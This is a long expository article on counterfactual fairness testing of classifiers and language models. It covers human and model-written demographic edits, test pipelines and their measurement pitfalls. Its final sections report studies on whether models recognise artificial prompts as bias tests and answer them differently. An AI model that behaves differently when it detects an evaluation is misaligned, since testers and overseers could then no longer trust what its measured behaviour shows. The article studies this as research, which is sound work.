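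1. The first worker marked the words that convey gender, race or age.
2. The second chose the group that each marked word refers to from a menu, for example "man", "woman" or "non-binary/underspecified".
3. The third received one marked word and a new group, and rewrote the passage. The instructions were to change every reference to that person, including the name if appropriate, and otherwise to keep the meaning as close to the original as possible.

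The work took 524 people five months and produced 98,583 pairs. Workers had to pass a separate test for each stage, and the researchers reserved harder material, such as long Wikipedia passages, for 163 of the best workers.

Gender accounts for 70.0% of the edits, race or ethnicity for 14.7% and age for 14.6%, mainly because English pronouns convey gender, so it appears in far more sentences than race or age. Within each attribute, the groups are roughly balanced after editing. The original texts mentioned men and white people more often, so the edits tend to replace them with other groups. If a tester compares originals with edits, any awkward phrasing the editors introduced will therefore appear more often in the version about the less common group.

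When several workers edited the same sentence, an average of 94.84% of the words at each position matched the majority's choice. That figure is high partly because most words in a passage don't change. Only 73.65% of whole edits matched the majority version. Some of the variation is harmless. For example, "Queen Victoria" can become either "King Victor" or "King Jacob".

Four experts also audited 300 pairs, with two of them judging each pair. The published rates count a fault if either expert flagged it:

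| Fault | Either expert flagged it | Both experts flagged it |
|---|---|---|
| The edit changes a fact about the world | 44.7% | 18.7% |
| The edit is incomplete or incorrect | 25.7% | 9.7% |
| The first worker marked a wrong word | 18.7% | 6.7% |
| Typos or unnatural wording | 18.0% | 5.3% |
| The text should have changed but did not | 3.7% | 0.3% |

The last column is calculated from the published agreement rates, assuming these are the share of pairs on which both experts made the same decision. Even by this more cautious count, about one edit in ten was incomplete or incorrect.

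The most common mistake of this kind was leaving some references to the person unchanged. One edited biography reads "In her second year he neglected his medical studies". In another passage, the book title "Invisible Victims" became "Invisible Young (18-44)", apparently because the worker copied a label from the menu.

### A model trained on the edits

The PANDA researchers used the edits to train a rewriting model with 406 million parameters, called the perturber. It takes a passage, a word in it and a new group, and returns the rewritten passage. They compared its output with human edits using BLEU, a measure of shared word sequences on which identical texts score 100. The perturber scored 86.7, compared with 80.6 for AugLy and 72.3 for TextFlint, which are both rule-based tools. Matching the human version took an average of 5.20 word changes for the perturber's output, 7.88 for AugLy's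 and 9.25 for TextFlint's.

In one example, the original sentence described a woman who bent over "to kiss her friends cheek". The perturber changed this to "his friends cheek", AugLy changed it to "him friends cheek", and TextFlint left the sentence unchanged.

The BLEU scores can be misleading, because a text that keeps most of its words scores well even if the important ones are wrong. The perturber was also trained on edits made under the same instructions as those in the comparison, which gave it an advantage over the other tools. The result shows that it imitates PANDA's editors well, possibly including their mistakes.

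The researchers then built a fairness measure on the perturber. They take an existing test set, keep the passages that mention a demographic group, rewrite each one and calculate a classifier's flip rate, which they call the fairscore. They also tried training classifiers on rewritten examples, a method they call fairtuning. For RoBERTa, the fairscores were:

| Task | Ordinary training | Fairtuning |
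|---|---|---|
| Is the sentence grammatical? | 6.93% | 3.78% |
| Is the review positive? | 2.55% | 1.02% |
| Do two questions mean the same? | 7.60% | 3.22% |
| Does one text follow from another? | 4.03% | 6.45% |
| Does a passage answer a question? | 2.17% | 1.67% |
| Average | 4.66% | 3.23% |

Average accuracy on the original tasks, which also included a text-similarity task, fell slightly from 84.29 to 83.91. The fairscore for the inference task rose, which means it got worse, but the dataset is small, so a few passages may account for the change.

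The improvement may not carry over to other ways of changing the group mentioned in a text. The same perturber rewrote both the training and test examples, so the classifier may have learned to ignore the changes this particular model makes. Similarly, Garg and colleagues' training worked mainly for the identity words it covered. The fairscore also combines gender, race and age in one figure, so it doesn't show which causes the flips.

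To check whether the rewrites had changed any correct answers, an expert labelled 125 rewritten examples, 25 for each task, and agreed with the original label on 116. Most of the other nine had doubtful labels to begin with. The researchers also give an invented case in which the rewrite itself changes the answer. "John saw his aunt" doesn't imply "John saw his uncle", but changing "aunt" to "uncle" makes the two sentences identical, so the first does imply the second.

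The perturber could also rewrite far more text than human editors could. The researchers applied it to the 160-gigabyte collection used to train RoBERTa, then trained a new model, FairBERTa, on the result. On CrowS-Pairs, FairBERTa came closer than RoBERTa to the ideal 50% for gender (51.5% against 55.0%) but was further from it for race (57.6% against 53.9%). The race score may reflect the faults in CrowS-Pairs more than bias in FairBERTa.

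### What human editors notice and miss

A careful human editor would handle the longer version of the Ellis note better than a word list, leaving the black stools black, keeping the patient's brother Mark a brother and recognising that "she" is the wife. Editors following PANDA's instructions change only the selected person, so Ms Ellis has a wife. Workers seem to have followed this rule, since the experts found no edit that changed a partner's gender to keep a couple heterosexual.

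The result is still flawed because "She says she had black stools last week" no longer makes clear which woman had them. The editor could write "She says Ms Ellis had black stools", but the tester would then have to add the name to the man's version as well. A person can spot this kind of problem, but PANDA's instructions don't provide for revising the original.

Several PANDA workers asked what to do about body parts, because the instructions told them to change a person's gender but leave the body as it was. The researchers kept those examples to include transgender people, and report that they are rare. That is a reasonable choice for general text, but in a medical test the body part may determine the correct treatment. Editors can keep such cases out of a test only if the tester lets them reject passages, as the expert did in the repairs by Zakizadeh and Pilehvar.

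Editors also bring their own assumptions. When asked to make a person called Malcolm African American, some PANDA workers changed the name, while others left it because they assumed he was already Black. Some marked "Australian" as a racial term, although Australians can be of any race. An optional survey asked workers for their race. Workers who identified as white alone made about 73% of the edits where the editor's race is known, but it is unknown for 47% of all edits. The researchers saw few signs that people edited worse when changing a text to describe a group they didn't belong to, though they didn't test this systematically. Nangia and colleagues collected no such demographic information about the writers of CrowS-Pairs.

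Some edits were offensive. One worker turned "white-trash" into "black-trash", and another edit changed "white supremacy" to "cherokee supremacy". The researchers first tried a toxicity classifier, but it missed edits like these and mostly flagged harmless passages with explicit themes. They then reviewed the changed phrases by hand and removed 43 examples.

An edit can follow the instructions correctly and still make a text false. In one passage, Queen Victoria becomes King Victor, who must live with his mother until he marries and takes an interest in the education of Albert, his future husband. The editor handled the many names and pronouns correctly, but no such king existed. This hardly matters for a sentiment classifier, because the tone stays the same, but a model that judges whether statements are true should respond to the change. The PANDA researchers advise against using the method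 on data for detecting misinformation.

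## Rewrites by language models and how they compare

The rewriting model trained on PANDA's human edits covers only gender, race and age. A general-purpose language model needs no such training, and a tester can use it for religion, disability or any other attribute by describing the change in a sentence or two. She has less control over the result, however, because the model may reword, add or drop things she never mentioned.

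### From an instruction to a usable pair

Most pipelines have four steps. The tester writes an instruction, often with a few worked examples. The model produces several candidate rewrites of each text. A program discards the obvious failures and ranks the rest. Finally, a person or a model checks the best candidate.

Asking for several candidates helps because single attempts often fail. Suppose each attempt has a chance p of being usable, and the attempts succeed or fail independently. The chance that at least one of k attempts is usable is then

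1 − (1 − p)ᵏ.

With p = 0.2 and 16 attempts, this comes to 97%. In practice, attempts tend to share mistakes, so the gain is smaller. The program also has to recognise the good candidate among the bad ones, which can be the harder part.

Fryer and colleagues built an early pipeline of this kind around LaMDA, a Google chat model with 137 billion parameters. They told the model to "make this not about Muslims", without specifying a replacement group. They chose to remove groups partly for safety, because they didn't want to ask a model to turn neutral text into text about a marginalised group. The model sometimes introduced another group anyway. In one comment, it changed headscarves to yarmulkes and "Muslim woman" to "Jewish man". The new comment is coherent, but the gender has changed along with the religion.

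The worked examples in the prompt showed unrelated rewriting tasks, and more specific examples made the results worse. The team tried seven examples about transgender people, the last two of which mentioned beauty pageants and Laurel Hubbard, a weightlifter from New Zealand. The model's responses to 100 comments then contained 31 references to weightlifters and 22 to New Zealand. With the general examples, the responses contained no references to either.

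The model returned up to 16 attempts per comment. A program removed copies of the input, strings of punctuation and similar failures, then applied three tests, each with a threshold of 0.5:

- BLEU, the measure of shared word sequences;
- BERTScore, which uses a language model to compare the two texts' meaning;
- a small classifier that estimates whether the text still refers to the group.

The program ranked the remaining candidates by the average of BLEU and BERTScore and sent only the top-ranked one to human raters. If no candidate passed, it ran the model again, up to five times.

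Raters judged whether each rewrite was fluent and consistent, whether it still referred to the group explicitly or implicitly, and whether it deserved the same label as the original, toxic or non-toxic. They also scored its similarity in meaning to the original from 0 to 4. A 4 meant that only the necessary words had changed, and a 3 allowed a similar or neutral substitute, such as "Christian" or "people". A 2 allowed changes of meaning, as in the guidelines' example of a meeting that opens with "a brief political statement" instead of a Muslim prayer.

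A rewrite counted as good if it met the first three criteria and scored at least 2 for meaning. That standard suits a broad search for unexpected weaknesses in a classifier, but it would be too loose for the Ellis note, where a change in meaning could change which treatment is right.

### Two hundred comments about Islam

For their main comparison, Fryer and colleagues took 200 non-toxic comments that refer to Islam from Civil Comments, a collection of English-language internet comments. They compared the prompted model with three other methods. Deletion removes listed words such as "Muslim" and "mosque". Substitution replaces them with Christian counterparts, such as "church" for "mosque". Polyjuice, a general rewriting model built on the much smaller GPT-2, makes changes such as negating a sentence or replacing words, and users can mark where to make a change with a blank. Polyjuice also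 had 16 attempts per comment, eight of them with the listed words blanked out, and its output went through the same filters.

| Method | Rewrites rated | Fluent | Group removed | Same label | Good | Good, with meaning score of 3 or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Substitution | 200 | 96.5% | 88.7% | 100.0% | 84.5% | 84.0% |
| Prompted model | 191 | 95.7% | 71.1% | 96.3% | 62.3% | 39.3% |
| Deletion | 200 | 46.6% | 87.6% | 99.5% | 33.0% | 33.0% |
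| Polyjuice | 162 | 71.2% | 15.4% | 88.8% | 10.5% | 4.9% |

The prompted model and Polyjuice produced nothing acceptable for some comments. Counted against all 200 originals, their success rates were about 59.5% and 8.5%.

Deletion often left gaps in sentences. One commenter had complained that an article never mentioned "islam", "islamic" or "Muslim", and deletion left three empty pairs of quotation marks. The method worked best when the listed word was an adjective the sentence didn't need. Polyjuice wrote fairly fluent sentences but rarely changed the right words.

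The prompted model's rewrites were as fluent as those made by substitution, but they did worse overall, mainly because 29% still referred to Islam. The selection step caused much of this. In a second round with four groups, 200 of the model's 387 top-ranked rewrites failed. For 105 of those 200, one rater found a plausible rewrite among the discarded candidates. Choosing these would have raised the success rate from 48% to 75%. The ranking may have contributed, since a rewrite that keeps the word "Muslim" is more similar to the original.

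Three members of the research team rated all the rewrites. They could not see which method had produced each one, but the published examples of deletion and substitution are entirely in lower case, so the raters could probably have guessed the method. All three were white citizens of Western countries, and the team acknowledges that this may have affected their view of which substitutes are neutral. The experiment included no human-edited versions, so it doesn't show how a careful editor would have scored on the same comments. LaMDA is far weaker than current models, so its 62.3% is a poor guide to what a prompted model can do now.

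### Why substitution lost its lead

Islam suits a word list well, because many of its terms have an obvious Christian counterpart. When the team repeated the comparison on other groups, substitution did no better than the prompted model:

| Group in the original | Prompted model, good rewrites | Substitution, good rewrites |
|---|---|---|
| Muslims | 58.5% | 80.0% |
| Jews | 50.5% | 50.0% |
| Gay, lesbian, bisexual and queer people | 48.5% | 50.0% |
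| Transgender people | 36.4% | 35.0% |

The substitution figures come from 20 comments per group, so a result of 50% is compatible with a true rate from about 30% to 70%. The near-ties therefore don't show that the methods are equally good. There is stronger evidence that substitution works better on comments about Muslims, where it succeeded on 16 of 20, than on comments about the other three groups, where it succeeded on 27 of 60.

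Part of the fall occurred because the list had no replacements for some words, such as "Israel" and "transition". The program left those words in place, so the comment was still about the same group.

Markedness, the habit of naming a group only when it seems unusual, explains another part. People write "same-sex marriage" and "transgender athletes", but usually just "marriage" and "athletes" for the majority. Changing "transgender athletes" to "cisgender athletes" (athletes who are not transgender) is grammatical, but the new phrase still brings transgender people to mind. Fryer and colleagues count this as an implicit reference to the original group.

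A prompted model can avoid the awkward label. One changed "Some people are born transgender" to "Some people are born left-handed", which reads naturally and keeps the point of the comment. But the pair no longer compares transgender people with others by gender.

### How the method changes the measured bias

Fryer and colleagues then used the good pairs to test Perspective API, a widely used toxicity classifier. Its score is the estimated probability that a reader would find a comment toxic. On average, the score fell by 0.08 after substitution, 0.15 after prompting and 0.17 after deletion. All three drops suggest that mentioning Islam raises the score, but the largest is about twice the smallest.

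One reason is that the methods make different comparisons. Write M for a comment's score when it mentions Muslims, C for its score when it mentions Christians instead, and O for its score when it mentions no religion. Substitution measures C − M and deletion measures O − M. If both had worked on the same comments, subtracting one result from the other would give

(O − M) − (C − M) = O − C = −0.17 + 0.08 = −0.09.

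Mentioning Christians would then also raise the score, by 0.09. This agrees with the team's conjecture that the classifier treats references to any religion as somewhat toxic. The figures for separate groups also fit this conjecture. Substitution lowered the score by 0.04 for comments about Jews and 0.05 for comments about Muslims, while prompting lowered it by 0.11 and 0.15. For the two groups defined by sexuality or gender identity, where substitution doesn't bring in another religion, it lowered the score slightly more than prompting did. The figures for each group rest on only seven to 16 substituted pairs.

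The subtraction is only a rough guide, because the three averages cover different comments. Substitution produced 169 good pairs, prompting 119 and deletion 66, and deletion worked only on the easy comments. The change to lower case may also have affected the scores.

Substitution gives the most relevant figure for a tester who wants to know whether the classifier treats Muslims worse than Christians. Deletion shows whether mentioning the religion matters at all. The prompted result is harder to interpret because the model replaced Muslims with whatever seemed to fit. In one comment, it changed "Muslim" to "American" and replaced the Muslim Brotherhood, Saudi Arabia and Qatar with Democrats, Republicans and the Supreme Court. The tester can avoid much of this by naming the new group in the instruction. She should also report how many originals she lost, since results from texts that were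 easy to rewrite may not hold for the others.

### Human and model edits as training data

In *People Make Better Edits*, Sen, Assenmacher and colleagues (2023) compared human edits directly with model rewrites as training data, rather than test data, for improving classifiers that detect sexism and hate speech. A training edit should change the correct label with as few changes to the text as possible, for example by turning a sexist sentence into a harmless one. In a fairness test, the edit should change the group and usually leave the label the same.

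The human edits came from earlier projects, in which crowdworkers edited the sexist texts and experts edited the hate speech. The team generated other edits with ChatGPT, Polyjuice and Flan-T5, a smaller open model. They trained classifiers on original texts mixed with one kind of edit, kept the amount of training data equal, and tested the classifiers on texts from other sources. Human edits gave the best results for hate speech, while a mixture of human and model edits did best for sexism. ChatGPT's edits were the most useful model edits and came close to the human ones.

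The edits differed greatly in size:

| Source | Tokens changed, sexism | Tokens changed, hate speech | Similarity of meaning, sexism | Similarity of meaning, hate speech |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 2.42 | 6.68 | 0.81 | 0.73 |
| ChatGPT | 11.64 | 14.5 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| Flan-T5 | 2.6 | 2.6 | 0.91 | 0.86 |
| Polyjuice | 1.71 | 1.67 | 0.90 | 0.89 |

In the sexist texts, ChatGPT changed almost five times as many tokens (words or parts of words) as people did. It rewrote "I do not like female engineering teachers" to say that the writer has no preference between female and male ones. The other two models often changed too little. For example, Flan-T5 replaced "more" with "less" in "Men are more willing to take risks than women", which is still a sweeping claim about the sexes.

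Two members of the team checked 600 model edits by hand. The edits failed to change the label in 57% of the sexism cases and 70% of the hate speech cases. ChatGPT failed less often than average, in 14% of the sexism cases and 42% of the hate speech cases.

The human edits had an advantage here because their creators had already removed the invalid ones. Sen and colleagues deliberately left the model edits unchecked to test how well a fully automatic process would work. Some of the benefit they attribute to human editing may therefore come from human checking.

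Younus, Qureshi and Caton later reached the opposite conclusion, finding that hate-speech classifiers trained on model edits could outperform those trained on human edits (Centre for Digital Policy, *Inclusive Counterfactual Generation*, 2024). They argue that minimal human edits can leave offensive content in the text, and designed their method to produce inclusive language. Sen and colleagues didn't try to optimise their prompts, so better prompts may explain some of the disagreement.

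Both results measure whether the edits help train a classifier to separate hateful text from harmless text, so they don't show which method makes better counterfactual pairs for testing. An edit that rewrites half the sentence may help training by adding variety, but in a test, a changed answer could then have several causes.

For a tester, the hand check is more useful than the classifier scores. It shows that a capable 2023 model often failed to make the one change it was told to make, so a tester can't assume a rewrite worked just because the instruction was clear. Neither experiment compares all three methods, since the one by Fryer and colleagues has no human edits and the one by Sen and colleagues has no word-list swaps.

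### Closer control in 2025 and 2026

Newer pipelines try to prevent off-target changes instead of filtering them out. The simplest way to do this is to write a more detailed prompt. Another approach accepts the changes and corrects for them by rewriting the text a second time, back to the original group.

Luo, Nahian and colleagues (2026), in *A Removal Based Approach to Improve LLM Faithfulness at Test-Time*, use model-edited prompts to test whether a model's explanation mentions everything that influenced its answer. Their editing model, Qwen3.5-27B, edits questions from BBQ, a multiple-choice test of social bias. It lists the details that might affect the answer, such as the people's race or where they met, and then removes or changes one of them.

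Under the prompt, the model must not add any new fact about the people and must leave the rest of the question as it was. When one phrase conveys two attributes, the model should remove only the targeted one, so "Person 1 is a gay man" becomes "Person 1 is gay" if the target is gender and "Person 1 is a man" if it is sexual orientation. After editing, the model must comment on whether the new text makes sense and give a verdict of yes or no. In one of the worked examples, a charity dinner becomes a restaurant opening, and the verdict is no because one guest is still described as a leading donor.

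Even with these rules, the editing model often mixed up which answer option referred to which person, so the team rewrote all the questions with neutral labels such as "Person 1" and "Person 2" before editing them. This made the edits more reliable, but few people refer to others that way.

When a text describes two people, the editor can also swap their attributes. If Person 1 is Asian and Person 2 is Black, the second version makes Person 1 Black and Person 2 Asian. Both versions then contain the same group words, so a rare or awkward label can't account for a difference in the model's responses. Luo and colleagues give an example from earlier research in which GPT-3.5 chose between two applicants for a nursing job. It chose the woman in 74% of trials, and when the applicants' genders were swapped, it chose the other applicant, now the woman, in 70%. Gender never appeared as a reason in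 its explanations.

A model may make extra changes even when the prompt forbids them. In October 2026, Zhang, Wu and colleagues described a stricter method in *Beyond Single-Attribute Auditing*. Their editing model, GPT-5.2, returns only the words to replace and their replacements, rather than the whole text. The words to replace must occur exactly once in the text, so a program can swap them without changing any other character. In articles and conversations, the prompt allows the model only to insert a phrase.

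The team used this method to build ComFair, a set of 479,066 texts that mention an additional attribute. "The female employee", for example, becomes "the older female employee". When a question compares two people, the model adds the same attribute to both so that the new word doesn't reveal the answer. GPT-5.2 then checks the result using a second prompt and rejects impossible combinations, such as a "child female employee". Because the same model does both jobs, it may miss its own mistakes. Two experts therefore reviewed a random tenth of the remaining texts, and 93.5% of the sample passed.

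That is far above the 62.3% for LaMDA, but inserting one phrase is much easier than removing every reference to a group. In a fairness test, comparing the original with the "Black" version shows the effect of mentioning race at all. To compare two groups, the tester needs the "White" and "Black" versions of the same text, with the word inserted at the same place in each.

The replacement format would also suit an ordinary gender swap. For the longer Ellis note, a model could make the patient a woman and keep her wife by returning six replacements:

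| Words to replace | Replacement |
|---|---|
| "Mr Ellis" | "Ms Ellis" |
| "his shift" | "her shift" |
| "his wife" | "her wife" |
| "drove him" | "drove her" |
| "She says he had" | "She says Ms Ellis had" |
| "his brother" | "her brother" |

The tester can check these six lines much faster than she can compare two notes. The phrase "black stools" stays unchanged because no line mentions it. The fifth line adds a name, so the man's version needs "Mr Ellis" there too. The list doesn't show what the model overlooked, such as a mention of the patient's beard.

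*Textual Data Bias Detection and Mitigation* (Görge, Gannamaneni and colleagues, 2025) combines a language model with a word list. GPT-4.1 proposed more than 1,000 words for each gender, and a human reviewer reduced the most frequent ones to 142 pairs. The reviewer removed "manageress" as archaic and "manager" as ambiguous. When the program replaces a word, a language model chooses the best-fitting listed alternative in 80% of cases, and the program chooses at random in the rest to keep the results varied. A model then checks the sentence for grammatical and factual errors.

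The program also skips sentences that contain a year or certain political and historical keywords, which would probably have prevented it from changing "Queen Victoria" to "King Victor". The researchers designed the system to balance training data, and a tester would not need its random choices. The rest would suit her well, because the model can use the context but every new word comes from a list she has approved.

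The edits by Görge and colleagues made the data more balanced, but models they trained further on that data did not consistently score better on bias tests.

### When a model writes the scenario

A language model can also write both texts of a pair from scratch. In *Toward Systematic Counterfactual Fairness Evaluation of Large Language Models*, Parziale, Catolino and colleagues (2025) present CAFFE, a tool that does this. They had GPT-4o mini reduce each pair in CrowS-Pairs to a topic and two groups, such as "emotional sensitivity, gay men, straight men", and two of the researchers corrected the results. The tester then chooses a purpose, such as asking a question or requesting a recommendation, and GPT-4o mini writes suitable prompts. One pair consists of a question about how emotional sensitivity affects the lived experiences of gay men and the same question about straight men.

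To decide how many pairs to write, the team measured the variety of the vocabulary as the entropy of the words divided by the number of words. They stopped when three new prompts in a row each added less than 0.02 bits per word. Half of the topics reached this point within about 12 prompts. Twelve pairs for each combination of 1,508 topics and four purposes made 72,384 pairs in total. This rule shows when the model stops producing new words, but new words don't necessarily reveal new kinds of bias.

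CAFFE compares the tested model's answers to the two prompts and reports a failure if their similarity is below a threshold, which the researchers set at 0.9. The failure rate depends heavily on the similarity measure. The researchers tried three measures on 10,858 pairs. With latent semantic analysis, which compares texts by the words that tend to occur together, GPT-4o mini failed 75.05% of the pairs. With a measure based on the language model BERT, it failed at most 6.32%. The researchers chose latent semantic analysis because it flagged the most pairs, but a measure can also flag more pairs by raising more false alarms.

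Many of these alarms are probably false. A good answer about the lived experiences of gay men should differ from one about straight men, so the pair is asymmetric. Two long answers can also fall below 0.9 just because the model phrased them differently. Parziale and colleagues acknowledge that a difference in meaning need not be unfair, and they leave the final judgement to the tester. So the 75% is better read as the share of pairs that someone should check than as a rate of discrimination.

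The same problem weakens their comparison with METAL, an earlier tool that tests models by swapping genders or synonyms in their prompts. On Llama-2, CAFFE reported failure rates of 0.94 for toxicity detection and 0.99 for sentiment analysis, compared with about 0.32 and 0.68 for METAL. The researchers took METAL's figures from the METAL paper and did not run the tool on their own prompts. The higher rates could come from the prompts or the scoring, so they don't show that CAFFE finds more real bias.

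DiscrimEval, which Tamkin, Askell and colleagues at Anthropic introduced in *Evaluating and Mitigating Discrimination in Language Model Decisions* (2023), leaves less to the model. A language model wrote 70 scenarios in which someone must make a decision about a person, such as whether to approve a loan. Each scenario has blanks for the person's age, gender and race, and ends with a question to which "yes" is the favourable answer. A program then filled the blanks with every combination of nine ages, three genders and five racial groups:

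70 × 9 × 3 × 5 = 9,450 prompts.

A second version of the test conveys race and gender through a name instead of a label.

Like other templates written by a model, these give the tester more varied situations than she would probably invent herself, and exact control over what differs within each pair. But the scenarios are tidy, self-contained summaries written for a test, which real loan files and triage notes rarely resemble.

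## Whether natural text changes the result

A test text can be unnatural because it is badly written, describes something that would hardly ever happen, or looks unlike the texts that the deployed model receives. The tidy scenarios in DiscrimEval have only the last fault. A language model can fix bad grammar without help, but it needs examples to make a note look like one from a particular hospital.

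### Fluency, plausibility and representativeness

A fluent text is grammatical and idiomatic. Testers measure fluency with human ratings, as Fryer and colleagues did, or with perplexity. To calculate perplexity, a language model estimates the probability of each of the n words from the words before it:

perplexity = exp(−(1/n) Σ log P(wᵢ | w₁, …, wᵢ₋₁)).

A perplexity of 20 means that the model's predictions were, on average, as uncertain as a choice among 20 equally likely words. A mistake such as "drove his in" raises perplexity, but so does correct but unusual wording. Text written by one language model tends to be predictable to another, so perplexity tends to make model rewrites look more natural than they are.

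Plausibility concerns a text's content. PANDA's passage about King Victor, for example, is fluent but implausible. Perplexity is a poor guide to plausibility, so for medical notes the tester needs someone like a triage nurse to judge whether the patient described could turn up.

Representativeness is how closely test text resembles real inputs, so measuring it requires a sample of those inputs. The tester can compare the two on length, topics, spelling errors and missing details. *FairFund-Bench* (Lukk, 2026) tests how models judge requests for financial help. Lukk wrote its 75 templates by hand, using 1,291,163 US GoFundMe campaigns to set their length and guide the choice of 15 scenarios.

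A stricter check is whether a judge can tell test texts from real ones. The usual score, AUROC, is the chance that a random test text looks more test-like to the judge than a random real one, so 0.5 means the judge is guessing. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) had 12 language models judge whether conversations came from tests or real use, and the models scored between 0.76 and 0.89. Bias tests made up only a small part of the collection.

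A fluent model rewrite can easily be unrepresentative of real text. A real triage note might read "54M, CP since end of shift, wife drove in", where "CP" means chest pain. If a model is told to make the patient a woman, it may return two well-formed sentences. If only the woman's version is tidied in this way, the tidying is an off-target change. If a model writes both versions, they match each other, but neither resembles the hospital's notes. *Small Changes, Big Impact* (2026) acknowledges this limit, describing its own model-written résumés as a standardised approximation that lacks the variability of human writing. The gaps it found are therefore not real-world discrimination rates.

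Models also leave traces of their own style. Li and colleagues found that, in real conversations, the choice of model writing the replies explained 11% of the variance in how much a conversation looked like a test. Having another model rewrite the last few messages did not remove the effect.

### Wikipedia sentences against templates

*Using Natural Sentences for Understanding Biases in Language Models* (Alnegheimish, Guo and Sun, 2022), an early comparison, found much less bias with natural sentences than with templates. The study collected Wikipedia sentences about 893 professions, shortened each one and added a word such as "where" so that a pronoun could follow, as in "A silversmith is a person who crafts objects from silver where". The templates were sentences such as "The metalsmith said that". The Wikipedia prompts averaged 16.4 words and the templates 4.2.

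They then measured the gap between the probabilities of "he" and "she" as the next word in four versions of GPT-2, a language model from 2019. They repeated the test with the profession replaced by "person":

| GPT-2 version | Wikipedia, profession | Wikipedia, "person" | Template, profession | Template, "person" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distilled | 0.051 | 0.024 | 0.173 | 0.120 |
| Small | 0.060 | 0.043 | 0.164 | 0.126 |
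| Medium | 0.042 | 0.042 | 0.142 | 0.080 |
| Large | 0.038 | 0.050 | 0.175 | 0.131 |

With templates, the gap was about three to five times as large. But 56% to 77% of it remained when the sentence no longer named a profession, so the templates were mostly measuring a general preference for "he". The gap also depended on the template's wording, as in the later tests of reworded templates. In one GPT-2 model, the average gap was 0.006 for "The ___ wanted that" and 0.266 for "The ___ drove because".

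The smaller gap for Wikipedia sentences doesn't prove that they measure bias better. The difference between the probabilities of "he" and "she" can shrink just because the model gives more probability to other words. Probabilities of 0.40 and 0.20 give a gap of 0.20, while 0.04 and 0.02 give a gap of 0.02, although "he" is twice as likely as "she" in both cases. The longer prompts may have made any pronoun less likely. They also come from natural text without being natural themselves, since few people end a definition with "where". Alnegheimish and colleagues warn against calling either evaluation more accurate.

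### Prompts that give the test away

Naturalness may also matter because an artificial prompt can reveal its purpose. In *Measuring Bias or Measuring the Task*, Gao and Kreiss (2025) varied whether the prompt contained an instruction and whether it mentioned gender. The plainest prompt was "There is a person with [physical attribute]", where the attribute was, for example, "a moustache" or "long hair". A second version began "Complete the following description", and a third added "while inferring the described person's gender".

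They used four task formats:

- completion, in which the model continues a description;
- association, in which it gives the first word that comes to mind;
- multiple choice, in which it picks the next word from a list;
- sentence completion, in which it picks a whole sentence.

The last two formats need an instruction, so only the mention of gender varied in them. The tests used six open models with up to 32 billion parameters, including Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-32B.

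Gao and Kreiss measured pronouns in two ways: by the probability the model gave to "he", "she" and "they" (counting forms such as "him" and "herself"), and by how often it actually chose each one over ten attempts. To compare two prompts, they calculated

shift = ½ Σ |P₁(g) − P₂(g)|,

where g runs over the three pronouns. If "he", "she" and "they" go from shares of 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2 to 0.3, 0.2 and 0.5, the shift is ½(0.3 + 0 + 0.3) = 0.3. In other words, 30% of the total moved from one pronoun to another.

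For most models, the average shift was about 0.5. Mentioning gender had a larger effect, around 0.6 for most models, than adding an instruction. It had almost no effect on Llama-3.1-8B. Across models, the shift was away from "he" and toward "they", while the result for "she" varied. Counting choices gave larger shifts than comparing probabilities, because a small change in probability can change which answer the model chooses.

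They also added a gender cue to two published bias tests. In one, models choose between women and men in sentences about, for example, fields of study. Adding "Gender Bias Test:" before the prompts cut Flan-T5-xxl's bias score from 0.80 to 0.19 on one set of items, and changed Flan-T5-large's from 0.42 to −0.10.

Gao and Kreiss therefore worry that good experimental control may undermine the test. A prompt stripped of everything but the attribute looks like a bias test, and models may have learned from published tests how to answer one. People behave similarly when they guess the purpose of a psychology experiment. Employers seem to do the same in audits. *Hiring Discrimination and the Task Content of Jobs* (2026) cites evidence that measured discrimination shrinks when employers detect the audit.

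Gao and Kreiss think it is enough that texts about gender bias use pronouns differently from other texts, and that models reproduce the difference. They don't claim that the models know they are being tested. An even simpler explanation for part of the shift is that the cues changed the question. A request for "a gendered pronoun" should get a different answer from a request for "a word". In the published multiple-choice templates, "They" is an option only in the version that mentions gender, and "She" is missing from that version. That alone would produce more "They" and less "She". The "Gender Bias Test:" result avoids this problem because the label leaves the question and the options unchanged.

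### Whether current models recognise a bias test

*The Audit Decides the Verdict* (Vohra and Ravikiran, September 2026) tested this question on five newer models, including GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5. The models judged job applications, loan applications and emergency patients, with names as the only sign of race and gender. In a separate session, each model saw a request it had already answered and had to say what the request was for.

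| What the request contained | Called a fairness or bias test, in the model's own words |
|---|---|
| Four identical profiles, names from four racial groups | 89% |
| Four identical profiles, differing in a hobby or neighbourhood | 89% |
| Four different profiles, names from four racial groups | 2% |
| Four different profiles, names from one group | 5% |
| One profile | 0% |

The models seem to have detected the identical texts rather than the racial contrast. This is encouraging for counterfactual pairs, because testers normally send the two versions in separate requests. It may not hold for a template such as "This person is a 38-year-old White male", which states the attribute more openly than a name does.

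The way of asking also matters. When the models had to choose from a list that included "a test of fairness or demographic bias", they chose it for 70% of the disguised racial comparisons, but also for 74% of those with no racial contrast, because the list had suggested the answer.

Recognizing a test would distort the result only if it changed the models' decisions, and the evidence on whether it does is mixed. Lukk had 14 models divide $10,000 among people asking for help. The gap between racial groups was $36 when the appeals were identical apart from the names, and $121 when the appeals differed. The models may have suppressed a preference when the appeals were identical, but an equal split is also the obvious response to identical appeals. Vohra and Ravikiran found that their models ranked otherwise identical profiles equally every time, even when the only difference was a hobby.

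Their test did not find a bias either, even with the comparison disguised. None of the 36 planned comparisons across hiring, lending and triage showed a statistically significant gap after correction for multiple comparisons. The hiring data ruled out a penalty for Black candidates of more than 0.052 places in a ranking of four. The lending and triage data were less precise, so the test could have missed a somewhat larger penalty.

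### Company details in hiring prompts

These requests were short and contained nothing about the employer. In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, Karvonen and Marks (2025) found that details about the employer can matter a great deal. They gave models real information technology résumés, with names that signalled race and gender, and asked whether to interview the candidate. Every prompt also told the model not to discriminate, using one of four wordings, and they averaged the results across the four.

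Karvonen and Marks found racial gaps of no more than about two percentage points in interview rates when they gave four open models a simple prompt. They then added a real company's name, location and a description of its culture from its careers page. With details from Meta, the gap for Mistral Small 24B rose from 2 to 11 points in favour of Black candidates. GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash developed gaps of 6 to 9 points when they had to answer only yes or no.

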